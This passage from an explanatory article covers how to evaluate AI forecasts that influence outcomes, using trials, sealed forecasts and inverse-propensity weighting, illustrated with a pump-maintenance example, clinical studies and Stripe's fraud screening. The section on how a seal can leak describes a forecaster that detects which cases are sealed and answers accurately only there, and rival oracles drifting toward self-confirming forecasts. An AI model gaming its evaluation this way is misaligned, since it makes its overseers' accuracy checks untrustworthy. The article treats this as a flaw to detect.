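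After excluding false alarms and other unsuitable calls, the researchers had 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that chance could explain. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5%. Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct. The researchers had to hide some alerts to measure the model's usefulness, but not its accuracy, because an alert cannot change whether the patient's heart has already stopped. Consistent with this, about 82% of the alerts that dispatchers saw were false, as were about 81% of the hidden ones.

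A pretrial risk score is harder to check, because a judge's decision can affect whether a defendant reoffends. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in four Utah counties. The PSA rates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A random draw determined whether the judge saw the PSA, and the result applied to all of a defendant's arrests. The researchers analysed 9,855 first arrests and followed each defendant for two years. Judges set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of cases when the score was hidden and in 46.1% when they saw it.

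The cases with a hidden PSA show how defendants fare when judges decide without it, but not how often defendants would reoffend if judges released them all without bail, because judges still set bail in most of these cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the same limitation in a Wisconsin trial that hid the PSA from a judge in a random subset of bail hearings.

### What to randomise, and who should know

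Randomising single pumps gives the most information for each forecast sealed. But the same engineers then work with both sealed and released forecasts, and they may apply what they learn from one pump to another. For this reason, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomised clinicians instead of patients, and each clinician kept the same assignment throughout. The protocol for *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* randomises whole sites, in this case 181 primary care practices. In the practices without alerts, a patient enters the trial at the visit when an alert would have appeared, so the software has to make hidden forecasts there too to identify a comparable group.

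Randomising larger units, such as whole depots, reduces precision because pumps at one depot share crews, managers and water quality. If each depot has 20 high-risk pumps whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, 200 pumps randomised by depot provide only as much information as about 103 randomised individually (200/(1 + 19 × 0.05)). The utility could also seal every forecast in randomly chosen months. Pumps with sealed forecasts would not then compete for crews with pumps whose forecasts were released, but a repair made in a released month would still protect the pump in the sealed month that followed.

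Ideally, nobody who can influence or judge the outcome knows which forecasts are sealed. In Copenhagen, dispatchers could not tell a suppressed alert from a call the model had not flagged, and the people who reviewed the recordings did not know the assignment either. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, a trial of automated emails, the researcher who ran the final analysis could not see the assignments until follow-up had ended. The Utah judges knew whether they had a score, but the defendants did not.

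Blinding the staff can distort the test when forecasts are delivered as alerts. If an alert is withheld, a dispatcher who trusts the system might be reassured by its absence, which wouldn't happen without the AI. The utility's note that no forecast is available avoids this problem, but it also reveals the result of the random draw.

Before launch, the utility can run the system in the background and withhold every forecast from the people who make decisions. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this *silent deployment*. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent deployment in 2024. The model forecast the length of stay for 1,052 hospital admissions, and the researchers scored the stored forecasts against the actual lengths of stay.

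Silent running can also reveal faults in the software. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes a check of 25 cases before a trial, which found four where the records system had filled in missing vital signs as zero. But practice varies widely, and *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found a lack of clear guidelines for silent trials. Random sealing can continue for as long as the system is in use, but a silent run ends at launch, so its results go out of date as pumps age and engineers change how they work.

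A forecast should stay sealed until the outcome is on record. If the engineers open a one-year forecast before the year is up, what happens to the pump afterward may depend on how they respond to it. Dropping such pumps from the analysis would bring back selection bias, since the engineers would probably open the forecasts for the pumps that worried them most. If a year is too long to wait, the utility can have the AI make a separate three-month forecast, score it after three months, and then unseal both, though this would leave the one-year forecast untested.

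### How a seal can leak

Engineers who find one forecast sealed may ask another AI. If it also says 60%, they will repair nine-tenths of the sealed pumps, and only 15% of those pumps will fail. The utility would then wrongly conclude that a 40% forecast for the no-answer world was much too high and that the AI's forecasts made no difference. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking a second oracle for this reason. The first oracle would do best by predicting what happens when only its own answer is hidden, but the question was about a world in which both answers are hidden. Holtman notes the same weakness in his own design.

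The utility can prevent this by using one draw to seal both AIs' forecasts for the same pumps. If each AI had its own 10% draw, both forecasts would be sealed for only about 10 of the 1,000 pumps, instead of 100.

Such coordination is harder between competitors. A commenter on Wei Dai's post describes several groups that each train a counterfactual oracle and end up learning from one another's published answers. Suppose two rival firms forecast the profits of the companies in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, and whenever one firm's forecast is sealed, the public almost always sees the other's. Each oracle then learns to forecast 70% of the undisturbed profit plus 60% of its rival's forecast. For the company that would have earned 6, both forecasts rise towards 10.5, the self-confirming number that sealing was meant to avoid. Each firm's error on its own sealed cases still falls almost to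 zero, so the problem is visible only in the rare cases where both forecasts are sealed and the company earns 6.

Outside information that would reach the engineers without the AI, such as a manufacturer's warning about a faulty bearing, is not a leak and belongs in the no-answer world. The warning becomes a leak if the manufacturer relied on the AI's forecasts, or if the engineers look for warnings only because a forecast is missing. The utility could detect the second case by checking whether the engineers consult outside sources more often for sealed pumps than they did before launch.

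Staff can also learn to anticipate the forecasts. After seeing a few hundred, an engineer may know that old pumps with high vibration get a forecast of 60%, and repair such pumps even when the forecast is sealed. If the engineers come to repair 70% of the sealed pumps instead of 40%, the failure rate among them falls from 40% to 25%. Two signs of this are that the gap between sealed and released pumps steadily narrows and that repairs on sealed pumps increasingly match the sealed forecasts. Engineers who rely on the AI may instead inspect less carefully, so that sealed pumps fail more often than they would have before the AI arrived.

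Spillover between pumps also changes the sealed group. Suppose the utility seals 50 high-risk forecasts and releases 150. The released forecasts lead to so many repairs that crews reach only 5 of the sealed pumps instead of 20. The failure rate among the sealed pumps is 55%, so a correct forecast of 40% looks too low. The gap in failure rates between sealed and released pumps also grows from 25 points to 40, which exaggerates the AI's value. To detect this, the utility can release a larger share of forecasts at some depots than at others. If sealed pumps fail more often where more forecasts are released, the two groups are competing for crews.

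The last kind of leak occurs when the forecaster can detect which cases are sealed. It could then forecast accurately in those cases, give any answer in the rest, and still score very well. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, an oracle with information that there would be no erasure would have no incentive to be accurate. A simple check is to compare the forecasts in the two groups, which should differ only by chance. In the Copenhagen data, the model raised its alerts after an average of 1.39 minutes in calls where dispatchers saw them and 1.33 minutes in calls where they did not, a difference chance could easily produce. A comparison of averages would miss errors that cancel out, so the evaluator should also check whether anything in a forecast predicts which cases were sealed.

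### Testing whether release changes the outcome

Comparing the sealed and released groups also tests whether the forecasts are performative. If releasing them has no effect on failures, the two groups of pumps should fail at the same rate, apart from chance.

Trials in other fields have found that giving people forecasts can change the outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which an AI read electrocardiograms and warned physicians about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without. Most of the benefit was among patients rated high-risk, whose hazard of death was 31% lower with warnings. The forecasts therefore helped prevent some of the deaths they predicted.

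*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found a similar effect in child protection. For a random set of reported families, social workers could consult a score that forecast whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in those families, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The workers consulted the scores in at least 73% of the decisions where they were available. Since the agency cannot visit every family, some of the difference could come from investigations that moved from families without scores to families with them.

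In Utah, the PSA clearly changed judges' decisions, but its effect on later crime is less clear. Imai and colleagues report rearrest rates for each type of decision. Combined, these come to about 16% when the score was hidden and 17% when judges saw it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many cases such a test needs. In their version, each case receives a yes-or-no prediction by the toss of a coin, and a chi-squared test compares the outcomes of the two groups. The coin toss matters because any good forecaster gives different predictions to cases that would have turned out differently anyway. If the event occurs at rate *a* in one group and *b* in the other, the number needed in each group is

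*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²],

where 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The same formula works for sealed and released forecasts. For failure rates of 40% and 15%, it gives about 25 pumps in each group. This is on the low side as a target, because it is the size at which an average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting the effect four times in five takes about 49 pumps in each group.

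The number needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks. If releasing the forecasts lowered the failure rate of the low-risk pumps from 10% to 9%, the formula would require about 6,600 pumps in each group, but the utility has only 800. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such settings *regions of indistinguishability*, where the allotted number of cases is too small to reveal the effect. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases in each group were too few to reveal an effect when the two rates were nearly equal. When they simulated performative effects in real datasets, the test could also need many more cases if one outcome was much more common than the other.

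They found no dataset designed to study the question, so they adapted one from a Japanese fashion website that had placed its recommendations in random positions on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (*p* = 0.014), but they detected no effect in the women's (*p* = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny and clicks were rare, so the test detected it only about half the time even with samples of 100,000, and 9% of the time with samples of 10,000. A position on a page is not a forecast, so this case is better evidence of the test's sensitivity than of how often forecasts influence events.

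Random predictions would send the utility's crews to the wrong pumps. Withholding real forecasts at random avoids this, but it measures the effect of releasing a forecast rather than the effect of the specific number in it.

Either test can miss effects that cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that predictions affect all cases alike. Suppose instead that releasing the forecasts prevented 50 failures among the 200 high-risk pumps but drew inspectors away from the other 800, causing 50 extra failures there. The overall failure rate would not change, so a test on the whole fleet would miss both effects at any sample size. Testing the two risk groups separately would reveal them. If the test finds no difference, the utility should also be careful about adding released pumps to the sealed ones to get a larger sample. With 10 pumps in each group, the test would usually miss even the drop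 from 40% to 15%, and adding the released pumps would bring back the outcome bias that sealing had removed.

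## Reweighting records when the chance of each action is known

When the utility drew lots for repairs, each of the 200 high-risk pumps had a 10% chance of going without one. An evaluator can therefore count each of the 20 unrepaired pumps ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar pumps that crews repaired. Twelve of the 20 failed, which counts as 120 failures among the 200. The 800 low-risk pumps were certain to go without repair, so each counts once, and they add 80 failures. The evaluator would therefore expect 200 of the 1,000 pumps to fail if nobody had repaired any.

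This method is *inverse-propensity weighting* (IPW), and a short calculation shows why it works. Let *Y* be a pump's no-action outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 for survival. Let *A* be 1 if the utility leaves the pump alone and 0 if it repairs it, and let *e* be the propensity for leaving it alone. The evaluator sees *Y* only when *A* is 1. The weighted record *AY*/*e* equals *Y*/*e* with probability *e* and zero otherwise, so its expected value is

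*e* × (*Y*/*e*) + (1 − *e*) × 0 = *Y*.

On average, then, every pump contributes its no-action outcome, including the pumps that crews usually repair.

The same weights work for scores. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) replaces *Y* with the squared gap between forecast and outcome, which gives the Brier score for a world where everyone receives the same action. The AI's losses on the 20 unrepaired high-risk pumps add up to 4.8, which becomes 48 after weighting by 10, and its losses on the other 800 pumps add up to 72. Its weighted average is therefore 120/1,000, or 0.120, compared with 0.161 for the rival. These are the true scores on no-action outcomes, and the evaluator recovered them from outcomes that the utility could observe. The ranking could still be wrong in an unlucky year, but the AI scores better whenever at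 least 8 of the 20 pumps fail, which happens about 98% of the time.

Boyer and colleagues show that the estimate is valid even if the forecasting model is badly wrong, which is necessary for a test of the model's accuracy. The estimate requires three conditions. First, within each kind of case, nothing that affects the outcome may also have influenced the action, which the random draw guarantees. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of the action in question (positivity). Third, the action must mean the same thing throughout, a condition that would fail if some cases recorded as "left alone" were in fact greased.

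### Three ways to average the records

Plain IPW adds up the weighted records and divides by the number of pumps, *n*:

(1/*n*) Σ *AY*/*e*.

If the utility leaves exactly 20 of the 200 pumps alone, this is the failure rate among the 20. But many systems make a separate draw for each case as it arrives. If each pump had its own 10% chance of being left alone, the number left alone would vary from year to year, typically between about 16 and 24. If it were 26, and 16 of those failed, plain IPW would give an estimate of 160 failures in 200 pumps, or 80%, mostly because the utility happened to leave more pumps alone than expected.

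The *self-normalised* estimator corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

Σ(*AY*/*e*) / Σ(*A*/*e*).

In the unlucky year it gives 160/260, or 62%. It is slightly biased in small samples because its denominator also depends on the draw, but it is usually much steadier than plain IPW. It also never gives a failure rate above 100%, which plain IPW can do.

The *doubly robust* estimator begins with a guess, *m*, from a model of the outcome, and uses the weighted records to correct it:

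(1/*n*) Σ [*m* + (*A*/*e*)(*Y* − *m*)].

Suppose the model guesses that 50% of the high-risk pumps would fail without repairs. Each of the 12 failures exceeds the guess by 0.5, and each of the 8 survivors falls short by 0.5, so the 20 pumps had 2 more failures than predicted. Giving each pump a weight of ten makes that 20 extra failures in 200 pumps, or 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 50% to 60%.

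The table compares the three for the 200 pumps, with a separate draw for each. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and its average over many draws. The last column shows the results if the log wrongly gives the chance of being left alone as 20%, so the evaluator uses a weight of 5.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard error | Average estimate with the wrong propensity |
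|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IPW | 60% | 0.17 | 30% |
| Self-normalised | 60% | 0.11 | 60% |
| Doubly robust, guessing 50% | 60% | 0.11 | 55% |
| Doubly robust, guessing 60% | 60% | 0.11 | 60% |

The error cancels in the self-normalised estimator only because all 200 pumps share it. Over the whole fleet, where the low-risk pumps have the correct weight of 1, the estimator would give 140/900, or about 16%, instead of 20%.

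Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, derive a formula that explains the doubly robust rows. The bias is the average of

(1 − true propensity/recorded propensity) × (guess − truth).

The bias is the product of the propensity error and the error in the guess, so it is zero if either one is zero. When the guess is accurate, the weights have nothing to correct on average, and accurate weights remove any error in the guess. In the table, a propensity error of one half and a guess 10 points too low produce a bias of only 5 points, while plain IPW with the same wrong propensity is 30 points too low.

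Their variance formula also explains why plain IPW is so unsteady. For the high-risk pumps, the variance is

[2.4 + 9 × (guess − truth)²] / 200.

The 2.4 comes from chance in the failures, so no guess can reduce it. Plain IPW is the doubly robust estimator with a guess of zero. That guess is off by 0.6, which more than doubles the variance. A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.1 and adds almost nothing to the variance, so even a rough model removes most of the avoidable noise.

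Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public datasets for which the right answer to every case was known. They hid the result of every action except one chosen at random, then tried to recover the error rate of a classifier from what remained, 500 times per dataset. Plain IPW and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the smaller error. An outcome model used alone, without weights, was much more biased, because it was too simple to capture the real pattern of errors. (The propensities in these tests were exactly right, so they demonstrate the gain in precision better than the protection against bad logs.)

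For a Brier score, the evaluator should guess the forecast's loss instead of the pump's failure. If the evaluator guesses that the AI's 60% forecast will have an average loss of 0.30 per high-risk pump, correcting that guess with the results from the 20 unrepaired pumps gives 0.24.

### How many records the weighted records are worth

The 820 unrepaired pumps contain less information than 820 pumps picked at random from a fleet that nobody repaired, because 20 of them carry so much of the weight. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

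(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The weights add up to 20 × 10 + 800 × 1 = 1,000, and their squares to 20 × 100 + 800 × 1 = 2,800. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000/2,800, or about 357. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by finding how many unweighted observations would give an estimate with the same variance.

The derivation assumes that the weights are unrelated to how far each outcome lies from the average. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting unrepresentative samples, calls such weights "haphazard". The pumps' weights don't fit this assumption, because the heavily weighted pumps are also the ones whose outcomes are hardest to predict. If exactly 20 high-risk pumps are left alone, a direct calculation shows that the estimate of the fleet's failure rate is about as precise as one from a random sample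 of 290 pumps.

Even 290 is too high for comparing the AI with its rival, because that comparison depends on the 20 pumps where their forecasts differ. The evaluator should compute the effective sample size for those pumps.

The probabilities used to choose actions when the records are made greatly affect how useful the records are. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a service with 10,000 items to recommend, to estimate how well it would do if it recommended only the best ten. Records from a system that chose at random among all 10,000 were mostly useless for this. When the system instead chose at random among the ten that looked best according to noisy estimates, 1,000 records were as informative as 100,000 from the first system.

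But an evaluator cannot use records concentrated in this way to answer a question about the other 9,990 items. Douglas and colleagues prove that if an evaluator knows nothing in advance about which decisions will need testing or how they will turn out, giving every action the same probability minimises the worst possible error. If the utility wants to compare two forecasters, it does know which decisions need testing, so it should randomise repairs among the pumps they disagree about.

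### Accurate forecasts and useful decisions

The utility can use the weighted Brier score to compare how accurate the forecasters are about unrepaired pumps. It needs a different method, *off-policy evaluation*, to estimate how many failures it would have if it let each forecaster direct the crews. Off-policy evaluation uses the same records to estimate how a different way of deciding would have turned out.

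Suppose the rule is to repair every pump with a forecast above 50%. With the AI's forecasts, crews would repair the 200 high-risk pumps and no others. With the rival's forecasts of 15% and 10%, they would repair nothing. For each rule, the evaluator keeps only the records where the utility happened to do what the rule prescribes, and divides each outcome by the propensity of that action:

(1/*n*) Σ [1 if the rule's action matches the action taken, else 0] × outcome / propensity.

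| Forecaster | Matching records | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|
| AI (repair 200) | 180 repaired high-risk pumps, 18 failures, weight 1/0.9; 800 low-risk pumps, 80 failures, weight 1 | 20 + 80 = 100 |
| Rival (repair none) | 20 unrepaired high-risk pumps, 12 failures, weight 10; 800 low-risk pumps, 80 failures, weight 1 | 120 + 80 = 200 |

The forecaster with the better naive score would have allowed twice as many failures. The estimate assumes that changing forecasters affects only which pumps crews repair, and it leaves out the cost of the crews. Following the AI takes 200 repairs to prevent 100 failures, so it saves money only if a failure costs more than two repairs.

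Accuracy and usefulness can each change without the other, because the value of a forecast depends on the rule that turns it into action. A forecaster that gave the high-risk pumps 95% would have a worse Brier score on no-action outcomes than the AI, 0.145 against 0.120, but would send crews to exactly the same pumps. If the utility lowered its threshold to 12%, the rival would also send crews to those same pumps, although its forecasts would be no more accurate. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point about advertising at Meta, where common measures of accuracy, including AUC, do not estimate what a new system's choices would earn.

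One set of records can test many rules, including some that nobody had thought of when the utility made the draw. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service built on this principle. The service chose news stories for the MSN home page and randomised a third of its choices. In ordinary A/B testing, each alternative runs live on its own share of visitors and is evaluated only on their data. With weighted records, the margin of error that covers all the alternatives at once grows only with the logarithm of their number. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues estimate that the data needed for 21 A/B tests would be enough to evaluate a billion rules.

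### When no weight exists

Reweighting doesn't work if the utility applies its threshold strictly. If crews repair every pump above 50%, all 200 high-risk pumps get a repair, the propensity for leaving one alone is zero, and the weight, 1/0, is undefined. Software may not report an error, because the records contain no unrepaired high-risk pumps that would need that weight. It will add up the 80 low-risk failures and estimate that 8% of the fleet would fail without repairs, when the true figure is 20%.

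*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the error is exactly the part of the total that comes from actions nobody took. Here, that is a fifth of the fleet times a 60% failure rate, or 12 percentage points. Neither more years of records nor any technique for limiting extreme weights would reduce it, because the data on those actions is missing.

Sachdeva and colleagues study three ways to choose a new decision rule from such records: forbid any action that never appears in them, fill the gap with a model's guess, or consider only rules that rarely call for unrecorded actions. They found the third particularly effective. For the utility, forbidding unrecorded actions would exclude any rule that leaves a high-risk pump unrepaired. That may be a sensible maintenance policy, but it leaves the 60% forecast unchecked. Filling the gap with a model's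 guess allows the forecast to be checked, but the result is only as good as the model. A doubly robust estimate doesn't help either, because without unrepaired high-risk pumps in the records, there is no data to correct its initial guess.

Chen and colleagues note that hospitals often use a strict threshold, giving patients extra help after discharge only if their risk index exceeds a fixed number, which rules out IPW. The pump records also cannot be used to estimate what would happen if every pump were repaired, because they include no repairs to low-risk pumps.

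### Tiny propensities and clipped weights

A propensity just above zero is allowed in theory but gives very noisy estimates. If each high-risk pump had only a 2% chance of being left alone, about four would go without a repair, each with a weight of 50. A single failure would move the estimate for the group by 25 percentage points. The standard error of plain IPW would rise to 0.38, and about one year in fifty would have no unrepaired high-risk pump.

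A common remedy is *clipping*, which replaces any weight above a chosen limit with the limit. With a limit of 35, the estimate for the high-risk pumps averages 42% instead of 60%, but its standard error falls to 0.27. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and noise, falls from 0.38 to 0.32. With a limit of 20, the estimate averages only 24% and the root mean squared error rises to 0.39. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) sets the limit by minimising an estimate of this error, which balances the added bias against the reduction in noise.

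Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) prove in *Double Clipping* that if outcomes are never negative, clipping the weights can only bias an average downwards. This makes an estimate of revenue cautious, but it makes a failure rate or a Brier loss look better than it is. The improvement is largest for the forecaster whose errors fall on heavily weighted cases. If the evaluator of the original records limited the weights to 5, the AI's score would improve from 0.120 to 0.096 and the rival's from 0.161 to 0.116, which would halve the gap between them.

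Lichtenberg and colleagues suggest also raising the smallest weights, so that the two biases partly cancel. This reduced the total error in a simulation with eight actions and 300 records, though they had no method for choosing the limits. Their proof requires every weight to be above zero, but in the pump records, the repaired pumps have a weight of zero when the target is the no-action outcome. Raising that weight would bring the repaired pumps' altered outcomes back into the score.

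In the 2% case, the self-normalised estimator does better than clipping, with a standard error of about 0.28 and hardly any bias. Lichtenberg and colleagues say clipping remains popular because it needs no outcome model and works where the other estimators are hard to apply, such as when the action is a whole ranked list.

### Overrides that nobody records

Weights are also wrong if someone changes the action after the draw. Suppose the computer leaves 20 high-risk pumps alone, but a foreman sends a crew to repair the eight that rattle. Without repair, each of those eight had a 90% chance of failing and each of the other twelve had a 40% chance, so 12 of the 20 would be expected to fail. The log now contains only 12 unrepaired pumps, each with a recorded propensity of 10%, and on average 4.8 of them fail. Plain IPW estimates the failure rate without repair at 24% and the self-normalised estimator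 puts it at 40%, but the true rate is still 60%.

The doubly robust estimator does not fix the problem here. With a guess of 60% for every pump, it gives an estimate of 48%. The guess is right on average but too high for pumps that don't rattle, and no model can distinguish them from pumps that do if the log doesn't record the rattle. The true propensity for going without a repair is zero for pumps that rattle.

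Agarwal and colleagues met this problem at MSN, where editors sometimes lock a story in place during breaking news. They report that typical systems record only the editors' choice, alongside the probability of the choice it replaced. In advertising, Malmir and colleagues find that the logs usually don't contain the probabilities. An advertisement passes through several ranking models, an auction and various business rules before anyone sees it, and no single step determines its chance of appearing.

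They therefore train a model to predict clicks, giving more weight to past cases that resemble what the candidate systems would show. They also estimate how much of each candidate system's output has little or no counterpart in the records. If that share is large, they recommend a live test instead of an estimate. This rule is reasonable for any evaluator who has to estimate the chance of each action afterward, which is less reliable than recording it at the time.

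### What to log

Dudík and colleagues call it "perfect logging" when the system records the actual probability of each action it takes. Agarwal and colleagues found that many things can go wrong on the way to this. Some systems store a link to a database entry that another program later updates, so the record no longer shows what the system knew when it decided. For each pump, the utility should record:

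- the facts available at the time of the decision, copied in full, and the version of the model that made the forecast;
- the forecast itself, and the action the usual rule would have chosen;
- the probability of each action, fixed before the draw, and the seed of the random number generator, so that an auditor can repeat the draw;
- the action the draw selected, the action the crew finally took, and the reason for any difference;
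- the outcome, after a waiting period that is the same for every pump.

The waiting period matters because a pump's failure is known the day it happens, while its survival is known only at the end of the year. If the evaluator scored each pump as soon as its result was known, every pump scored by June would be one that had failed.

### Fraud screening at a payments firm

Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, has used these weights to check its fraud detection. Its model gives each payment a risk score, and in the example in Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, the system blocks payments that score above 50. Because a blocked payment never goes through, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. When Stripe retrained the model after a year of blocking, the new model looked much worse in testing than the old one had, largely because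 the most obvious fraud had been blocked and was missing from the data.

The solution was to let a few high-scoring payments through at random. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50, and 10,000 of those are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50, and the system lets 5% of them, or 5,000, through. Of those, 4,000 are fraudulent. Because only one in 20 was let through, each counts as 20, so the model's threshold catches an estimated 80,000 frauds. That means 80% of the payments the model flags are fraudulent, and it catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the weights, it would seem to catch only 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%.

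Stripe later made the chance of release depend on the score. Payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, go through fairly often, while those with the highest scores go through perhaps once in 1,000 or 10,000 times. This limits losses from fraud but gives the high-scoring payments that do go through very large weights. When Stripe tracked its model's performance over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a weight of 10,000 entered or left the window. Manapat recommends checking how stable such figures are by resampling the records with replacement many times and recomputing the figures each time.

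He also warns that the cases have to be independent. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, and ten separate draws would treat those attempts as unrelated payments. The system should make one draw for the whole checkout session and apply it to every attempt. A second Stripe talk, Senthil Nathan's *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, lists this kind of evaluation among three major problems the firm had to solve in building its fraud system. Neither talk independently tests how accurate the estimates were, but they show a firm deliberately accepting some fraud to obtain them.

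### Using the treated half of a trial

IPW for the no-action outcome discards every case where someone acted, which is half the data in a trial that gives half its patients an intervention. Chen and colleagues developed a way to use the treated patients too when estimating how well a model ranks people by their risk without treatment.

Simply averaging the AUC of the two groups penalises a model for giving high ratings to the people the intervention helps most. According to their theorem, the average also overstates or understates how much better the model is than guessing, depending on how common the event is and how much the intervention changes that overall.

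Suppose the utility tested both effects by repairing half of all 1,000 pumps at random, and repairs did nothing for low-risk pumps. The AI's AUC would be 0.75 among the unrepaired pumps but 0.50 among the repaired ones, because they would all have a 10% risk. The average, 0.625, is 0.125 too low. According to the theorem, the general stretching adds 0.097 and the penalty for rating the most fixable pumps highly subtracts 0.222.

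Their correction, *nuisance parameter weighting*, keeps the AUC from the untreated group and computes a second one from the treated group in two ways. The first uses a model trained on the untreated group to estimate how likely each kind of case is to have the event without treatment. A repaired high-risk pump then counts as 0.6 of a failure and 0.4 of a survival, whatever happened to it. The second starts from the treated cases' observed outcomes and reverses the estimated effect of treatment, which for the high-risk pumps means adding 50 percentage points to the observed 10% failure rate. The method averages the two results and combines that average with the untreated group's AUC, weighting each by the size of its group.

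Chen and colleagues tried this on a trial at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, with 1,518 discharged patients. Staff telephoned 876 of them to check on their recovery, and the other 642, the untreated group, got no call. Within 30 days, 17.4% of the first group and 19.3% of the second had an unplanned readmission. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model from Epic, a medical records company, predicted readmission better than the index it already used. Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from the trial to find how many patients they needed to detect an improvement 80% of the time. They needed more than 1,000 patients, 423 of them untreated, when they analyzed only the untreated patients, and about 200 when they used the new weights.

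This fivefold saving shows how readily the method declares Epic's model better, but not how accurately it measures the difference. A method biased in favour of that model would also reach 80% quickly, and the naive average needed only about 500 patients. The evidence on accuracy comes from the paper's other experiments, where the true answers were known. In simulated trials with 200 cases, the new method had a smaller error than using the untreated group alone for most models, even with poor estimates of risk and treatment effect, and its advantage was larger with good estimates. In a dataset on antibiotic resistance, where laboratory tests showed what would have happened under either drug, it ranked models better with up to 1,000 patients, and the advantage faded as the sample grew.

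The method therefore depends on good estimates of each person's untreated risk and of how much the treatment helps them, as Chen and colleagues stress. A sample of 200 from the hospital trial would include about 85 untreated patients, of whom about 16 were readmitted, which is very few for estimating either. The telephone calls made only a small difference, so the method had little to correct. Repairs cut the failure rate of the high-risk pumps from 60% to 10%, and an error in estimating such a large effect would distort the score much more. The evaluator should avoid using the AI's own forecasts as the estimates of untreated risk, because those forecasts would then be scored partly against themselves.

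## Checking accuracy when nothing was randomised

Most organisations never choose actions at random. Their records show what engineers or doctors did and what happened next, but not how likely each action was. An evaluator can still use these records, but only by making an assumption in place of randomisation. Strong assumptions give a single figure for a forecaster's accuracy, while weaker ones give only a range or a figure for some of the cases.

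### Estimating the missing propensities

Suppose the engineers decide for themselves which 180 of the 200 high-risk pumps to repair, and favour pumps that rattle. Eighty of the 200 rattle and have a 90% chance of failing without a repair. The other 120 are quiet and have a 40% chance, so the average is still 60%. The engineers repair 76 of the rattling pumps and 104 of the quiet ones. On average, 10 of the 20 unrepaired pumps fail, or 50%.

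If the log records which pumps rattled, the evaluator can estimate the propensities by counting. Engineers left 1 in 20 rattling pumps and 1 in 7.5 quiet pumps unrepaired, so the weights are 20 and 7.5. The 20 unrepaired pumps then represent 200 pumps with 120 failures, which gives the correct rate of 60%. If the log doesn't record the rattle, every unrepaired pump gets a weight of 10 and the estimate stays at 50%.

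The method therefore assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, so the evaluator needs to know about the rattle even though the forecaster doesn't. Statisticians call this assumption *conditional exchangeability*, or "no unmeasured confounding", and the evaluator cannot confirm it from the records.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend the weights to treatments that can start at any time. To test a forecast of risk without treatment, they follow each patient until treatment begins and then drop the patient from the analysis. Similar patients who are still untreated get extra weight to stand in for those who left. The evaluator can then compute the usual measures:

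- For calibration, sort the patients into ten groups by forecast, and compare each group's average forecast with its weighted share of events.
- For the AUC, compare pairs of patients and multiply the two patients' weights to get the weight of the pair.
- For the Brier score, weight each patient's squared gap.

Keogh and van Geloven applied this to 43,190 people who joined the US liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019. They forecast each person's risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The forecast risk averaged 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. After weighting, the ratio of observed to forecast events was 0.98 without a transplant and 1.06 with one, so both forecasts were about right on average. The AUC was 0.78 without a transplant but only 0.55 with one, so the model was barely better than chance at ranking patients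 by their risk with a transplant.

Scoring the patients who went without a transplant, with no weighting, would have given almost the same AUC but a very different overall error. Compared with a model that gives everyone the same risk, the no-transplant model reduced the Brier score by 67% with weighting and by 18% without. The 67% is hard to believe, because a model with an AUC of 0.78 can reduce the score by at most 56%, even with perfect calibration. At least one of the weighted AUC and the 67% must be wrong, so the calibration result is safer to rely on.

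Simulations provide better evidence for the method because the right answers are known. When the method's assumptions held, the weighted measures matched the true values. When Keogh and van Geloven broke an assumption, the weighted measures were biased. Even so, in one set of simulations they were closer to the true values than the unweighted measures in 58 of 64 comparisons.

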